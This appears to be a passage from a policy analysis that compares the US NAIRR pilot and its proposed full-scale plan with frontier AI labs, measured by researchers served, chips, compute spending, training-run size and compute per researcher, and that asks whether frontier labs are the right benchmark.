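If each of the 800 projects involved five people, the pilot has served about 10,000 people since 2024, made up of 4,000 on projects and the 6,000 students. The team size is an assumption. OpenMined reported that most active users were graduate students, which suggests a professor with a few students. With three to ten people per project, the total would be 8,400–14,000. Most of them are probably at institutions that already do a lot of research, since 69 percent of requests came from universities in the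 top category for research activity.

A running total overstates how close the pilot is to the Task Force's target of 50,000 people, each with 1,000 node-hours a year, because it adds up people from different years. NSF's count rose by about 400 between September 2025 and September 2026, from over 400 teams to over 800 projects. At three to ten people each, that is 1,200–4,000 researchers in a year. The 6,000 students over roughly two years add 3,000 a year, bringing the total to 4,200–7,000 people a year.

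| | Pilot | Share of initial target | Share of full-scale target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing per year, in A100-equivalent hours | 5.8–23.1M | 2–12% | 1–4% |
| People per year | 4,200–7,000 | 8–14% | 3–5% |
| People since 2024 | 8,400–14,000 | 17–28% | 6–9% |

The shortfall in computing is probably larger than the shortfall in people, but the yearly ranges overlap, and the difference depends on counting classroom students. Each student in the sample course used 20 GPU-hours, compared with 4,000 per person in the Task Force's target. Without classroom students, the pilot reaches 2–8 percent of the initial target for people each year, and the two shortfalls are about the same size.

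The number of students the pilot can reach depends on instructors as well as on the supply of computing. The education company Vocareum offered online notebooks and cloud resources for 20,000 students, more than three times as many as the whole pilot had reached by March 2026. Filling those places requires instructors who will build courses around the resources, and the pilot expects each instructor to arrange most of the technical support.

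## How the proposal and the pilot compare with frontier labs

The NAIRR Task Force justified its plan partly by a "growing resource divide" between most researchers and the best-equipped organisations. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, are among the best-equipped. The gap between them and the NAIRR varies greatly depending on whether it is measured by chips, yearly spending, the size of a single training run or computing per researcher.

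### Chips

The research group Epoch AI estimates the size of AI data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated in November, lists a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon runs for Anthropic as the largest. Its computers can draw about 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), led the list in September and is now second with 946 megawatts. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has 824 megawatts.

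Megawatts are only a rough measure of computing capacity, because some chips do more computation per watt than others. Colossus 2 is still the largest by computing capacity. In June, Epoch AI projected that it would reach about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July, compared with 820,000 at New Carlisle.

The table compares the NAIRR with Colossus 2. The figures in the full-scale rows depend on which GPU the Task Force had in mind. The pilot's row converts its estimated 5.8–23.1 million A100-equivalent hours a year into the equivalent number of H100s running continuously.

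| | H100-equivalents | Share of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full-scale NAIRR, V100 hours | 8,000–10,000 | 0.7–0.9% |
| Full-scale NAIRR, A100 hours | 20,000–26,000 | 1.8–2.4% |
| Full-scale NAIRR, H100 hours | 64,000–82,000 | 6–7% |
| Pilot | 210–830 | 0.02–0.08% |

At full speed, Colossus 2 could do a year of the pilot's computing in two to seven hours and, on the A100 assumption, a year of the full-scale NAIRR's in seven to nine days. In practice it would need somewhat longer, because idle time and maintenance hold average power use at such sites to 60–80 percent of capacity, according to Epoch AI.

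Epoch lists the users of each site but gives no total for each lab, so the totals here count only sites where a lab is the sole listed user. Anthropic's total is about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, counting expansions due by September 2026, and OpenAI's is about 1.15 million, counting expansions due by November. Both are probably too low because they leave out shared sites, including Colossus 2 and several that OpenAI shares with Microsoft. Epoch also estimated, in *Largest AI Data Center*, that its data covered only 26 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in March 2026. Even so, Anthropic's total is roughly 70–90 times the capacity of the full-scale NAIRR.

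Labs use many of these chips to answer customers' requests, so a count of chips overstates what their researchers have.

### Spending on computing

Anthropic's plan to sell shares has made its costs public. It spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Its compute spending was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Josh You's analysis for Epoch, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That rate is close to $40 billion a year, or about 90 times the $440 million a year in the Task Force's plan. At that rate, Anthropic spends as much as the NAIRR's proposed six-year budget in less than four weeks.

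The comparison was very different in 2023, when the Task Force reported. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing that year, slightly less than the proposed NAIRR would have cost per year. If Congress had funded the plan immediately, US academics would have shared a budget about as large as one young frontier lab's computing budget.

Part of the present spending gap comes from paying more to get computing quickly. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that $5.0 billion of its third-quarter computing came under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its multi-year contracts. The NAIRR would have paid for machines with a life of up to six years, so each dollar should have bought more computing.

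There is less public evidence for OpenAI. Josh You finds that OpenAI's computing costs have been growing about threefold a year, compared with fourfold at Anthropic. Epoch earlier estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion in 2024, with about $5 billion going to research and development and the rest to serving users. The research and development spending was 11 times the NAIRR's proposed annual budget.

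Much larger figures also circulate, but they are multi-year commitments. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic has committed about $895.4 billion, mostly to computing and infrastructure. Rijo describes these commitments as covering the next two decades, which would average about $45 billion a year. Parekh (2026) gives OpenAI's total as $750 billion in the headline of a September newsletter, *AI*.

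### The size of a training run

The best measure of what a lab can do in one project is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a single training run. The Task Force wanted the full-scale NAIRR to support 75,000 ordinary users plus 120 teams a year working on problems the size of GPT-3. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, so 120 such runs would take about 3.8 × 10²⁵.

Epoch estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations. All 120 projects together would have used less than twice that amount, and OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 five months before the Task Force reported. Epoch estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 13 times as many as the 120 projects combined.

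The NAIRR could have done more than this minimum. The plan set aside about 300 million GPU-hours for the 120 teams. On A100s running at 40 percent of their rated speed, those hours would supply 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In a year, the entire full-scale NAIRR would supply 2.5–3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, half to two-thirds of the compute used to train Grok 4. The pilot's yearly supply, counted the same way, is between 2.6 × 10²⁴ and 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That would cover 8–33 GPT-3 training runs or at most half of GPT-4's, but only if the pilot did nothing else and could link machines in different states.

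Training GPT-3 is now a small job by frontier standards. At 40 percent of its rated speed, Colossus 2 could do the arithmetic for one such training run in about 12 minutes and for all 120 in a day.

The size of the largest runs of 2026 is harder to estimate. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, urges AI companies to publish the amount of computing used for each model, which they know and could release immediately. Without those figures, analysts have to infer a run's size from the hardware and the run's probable length. Colossus 2 could supply about 3.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, seven times the estimate for Grok 4, but the whole site need not work on a single run, so this figure is not an estimate for any actual model. In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that the largest run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents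 if trends held.

### What a trillion-parameter machine would mean now

The Task Force's goal was a machine able to train a trillion-parameter model, which in 2023 sounded like a frontier machine. That goal is now too vague to guide a purchase, because one trillion-parameter model can need forty times as much computing to train as another.

A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. Training one with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, in line with DeepMind's 2022 findings, takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Finishing in 90 days at 40 percent of rated speed would require 39,000 H100s, more than the whole full-scale NAIRR on the A100 assumption. At the $2.20 per H100-hour that NSF paid in San Diego, the run would cost about $185 million, nearly the largest award the Task Force allowed.

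A sparse model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Around 970 H100s could do that in 90 days, for about $4.6 million at the San Diego price. That excludes the cost of experiments, failed attempts and staff.

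The NAIRR Task Force did not say whether it meant dense or sparse models. Its two examples of models above a trillion parameters, one from Google and one from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, were both sparse. If it meant sparse models, the goal has become feasible. The supercomputer due at UT Austin in 2027 could probably train a sparse model like Kimi K2 in a few weeks if one project had the whole machine.

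If the goal was to let academics work at the scale of the largest models, it is now far out of reach. Matching Grok 4's estimated training run in 90 days would take about 160,000 H100s. At San Diego's price of roughly $39,000 per chip, including storage and two years of operation, that machine would cost $6.3 billion, more than twice the NAIRR's proposed six-year budget. A large buyer would get a discount, but not one big enough to change that conclusion. A new plan would do better to specify how many FLOP a single training run should use and how long it may take.

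### Computing per researcher

If the Task Force's target of 4,000 GPU-hours a person means A100 hours, each user would have the equivalent of about one-seventh of an H100 running all year. The pilot reaches an estimated 1,200–4,000 researchers a year, and its supply works out to between one-twentieth and seven-tenths of an H100 for each. The pilot may therefore give each researcher about as much computing power as the full NAIRR would have, but it reaches fewer researchers.

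Both the number of researchers at a frontier lab and their share of its chips are uncertain. Suppose Anthropic has 5,000 researchers and gives them a tenth of its 1.8 million H100-equivalents. Each would have 36 H100s, about 250 times the NAIRR target. If it instead has 2,500 researchers and gives them half the chips, each would have 360 H100s, or 2,500 times the target.

These averages exaggerate the difference for serious projects. Most NAIRR users would be students or occasional users who need far less compute than a professional AI researcher, while each of the 120 large teams would have the equivalent of 90 H100s all year. For a small academic team, that would be close to the cautious estimate of the compute available to the same number of people at Anthropic, but the team could not borrow 100,000 chips for a month to test an idea at full scale, as a lab can.

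### How the gap changes over time

The Task Force planned to spend the same $750 million on each purchase, every two years, but computing at the frontier has grown rapidly. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The record for the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

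A fixed budget still buys more computing with each successive purchase. Epoch estimated in 2024 that the performance per dollar of leading AI chips improves by about 30 percent a year. The table projects how much computing the NAIRR's three planned purchases would buy at that rate and at a more optimistic 50 percent, with the first purchase set to 1.

| Years after first purchase | NAIRR purchase, 30% a year | NAIRR purchase, 50% a year | All AI chips sold, 2.5-fold a year |
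|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 2.9 | 5.1 | 39 |

By the third purchase, the NAIRR would be buying about three times as much computing as at the start, but its share of all new computing would have fallen by 93 percent, or by 87 percent with the faster improvement. At the 30 percent rate of improvement, the provider budget would have needed to almost double every year to keep that share constant, from $375 million in year 1 to about $5 billion in year 5. Cheaper chips alone cannot close the gap, because most of the frontier's growth comes from companies spending more.

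The trend may not last. New capacity grew roughly sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI sees signs of further slowing, though these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. If growth fell to 30 percent a year, a flat NAIRR budget would keep pace.

For researchers who mainly run large models rather than train them, a public machine kept for six years may also fall behind faster than a comparison of operations per second suggests. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

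### Whether frontier labs are the right comparison

The main objection to these comparisons is that the Task Force did not design the NAIRR to compete with companies. Its four goals were to spur innovation, broaden the range of people in AI, improve capacity and advance trustworthy AI. A programme can meet these goals without training a frontier model. Klosowski (2026) makes a similar case in *US should help hospitals and universities build AI*. Companies produced more than 90 percent of the notable models that Stanford's AI Index tracked for 2025, but universities and hospitals know which questions matter in their own work and can test models outside the setting where developers built them. Klosowski founded an initiative for shared AI infrastructure, so he has an interest in such programmes.

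Older surveys partly support the objection. In *The Main Resource is the Human*, a 2023 CSET survey of more than 400 AI researchers, respondents named talent as a constraint more often than computing. Their answers predate most current work on large language models. For *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal and colleagues (2024) surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions and found that most could typically use between one and eight GPUs. They also showed that four GPUs could train a billion-parameter language model in 18 days. That is about 1,700 GPU-hours, less than half of what the Task Force planned for each user.

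Other work on AI safety needs far more than that, though much less than a frontier training run. The table gives approximate sizes, assuming chips train at 40 percent of their rated speed.

| Work | A100-equivalent hours | Share of the pilot's yearly supply |
|---|---|---|
| One user's yearly share in the Task Force's plan | 4,000 | Under 0.1% |
| Training one 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch | 51,000 | 0.2–0.9% |
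| Gemma Scope interpretability tools | 145,000 | 0.6–2.5% |
| Running a trillion-parameter open model on 16 H100s for a year | 445,000 | 2–8% |
| Training GPT-3 | 700,000 | 3–12% |
| Training a sparse model like Kimi K2 | 6.6 million | 29–114% |
| Training a dense trillion-parameter model | 270 million | 12–46 times |

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025), the source of the 6.9-billion-parameter model, tested whether removing text about biological threats from the training data makes a model safer. The researchers had to train several models from scratch because the question was what a model learns during training. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope (2024) is a set of tools that break down a model's internal activity into features people can interpret. Building them took more than a fifth of the computing used to train GPT-3, but other researchers can now use them on a few GPUs.

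Evaluating models can cost even less. In a test described in *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so Epoch could study a serious security risk without training a model.

These examples suggest that much useful research needs more computing than one user's share but less than a single GPT-3 training run. The pilot could support 40–160 projects the size of Gemma Scope each year if it did nothing else. Frontier labs are therefore a poor standard for judging how well the NAIRR serves most of its users, though a fair one for the trillion-parameter machine and for research on effects that appear only when developers train very large models.

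For some of that research, the main obstacle is access to models rather than computing. Interpretability research requires a model's weights, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep those of their leading models private. Even with every GPU in the Task Force's plan, outside researchers could not study the internals of those models.
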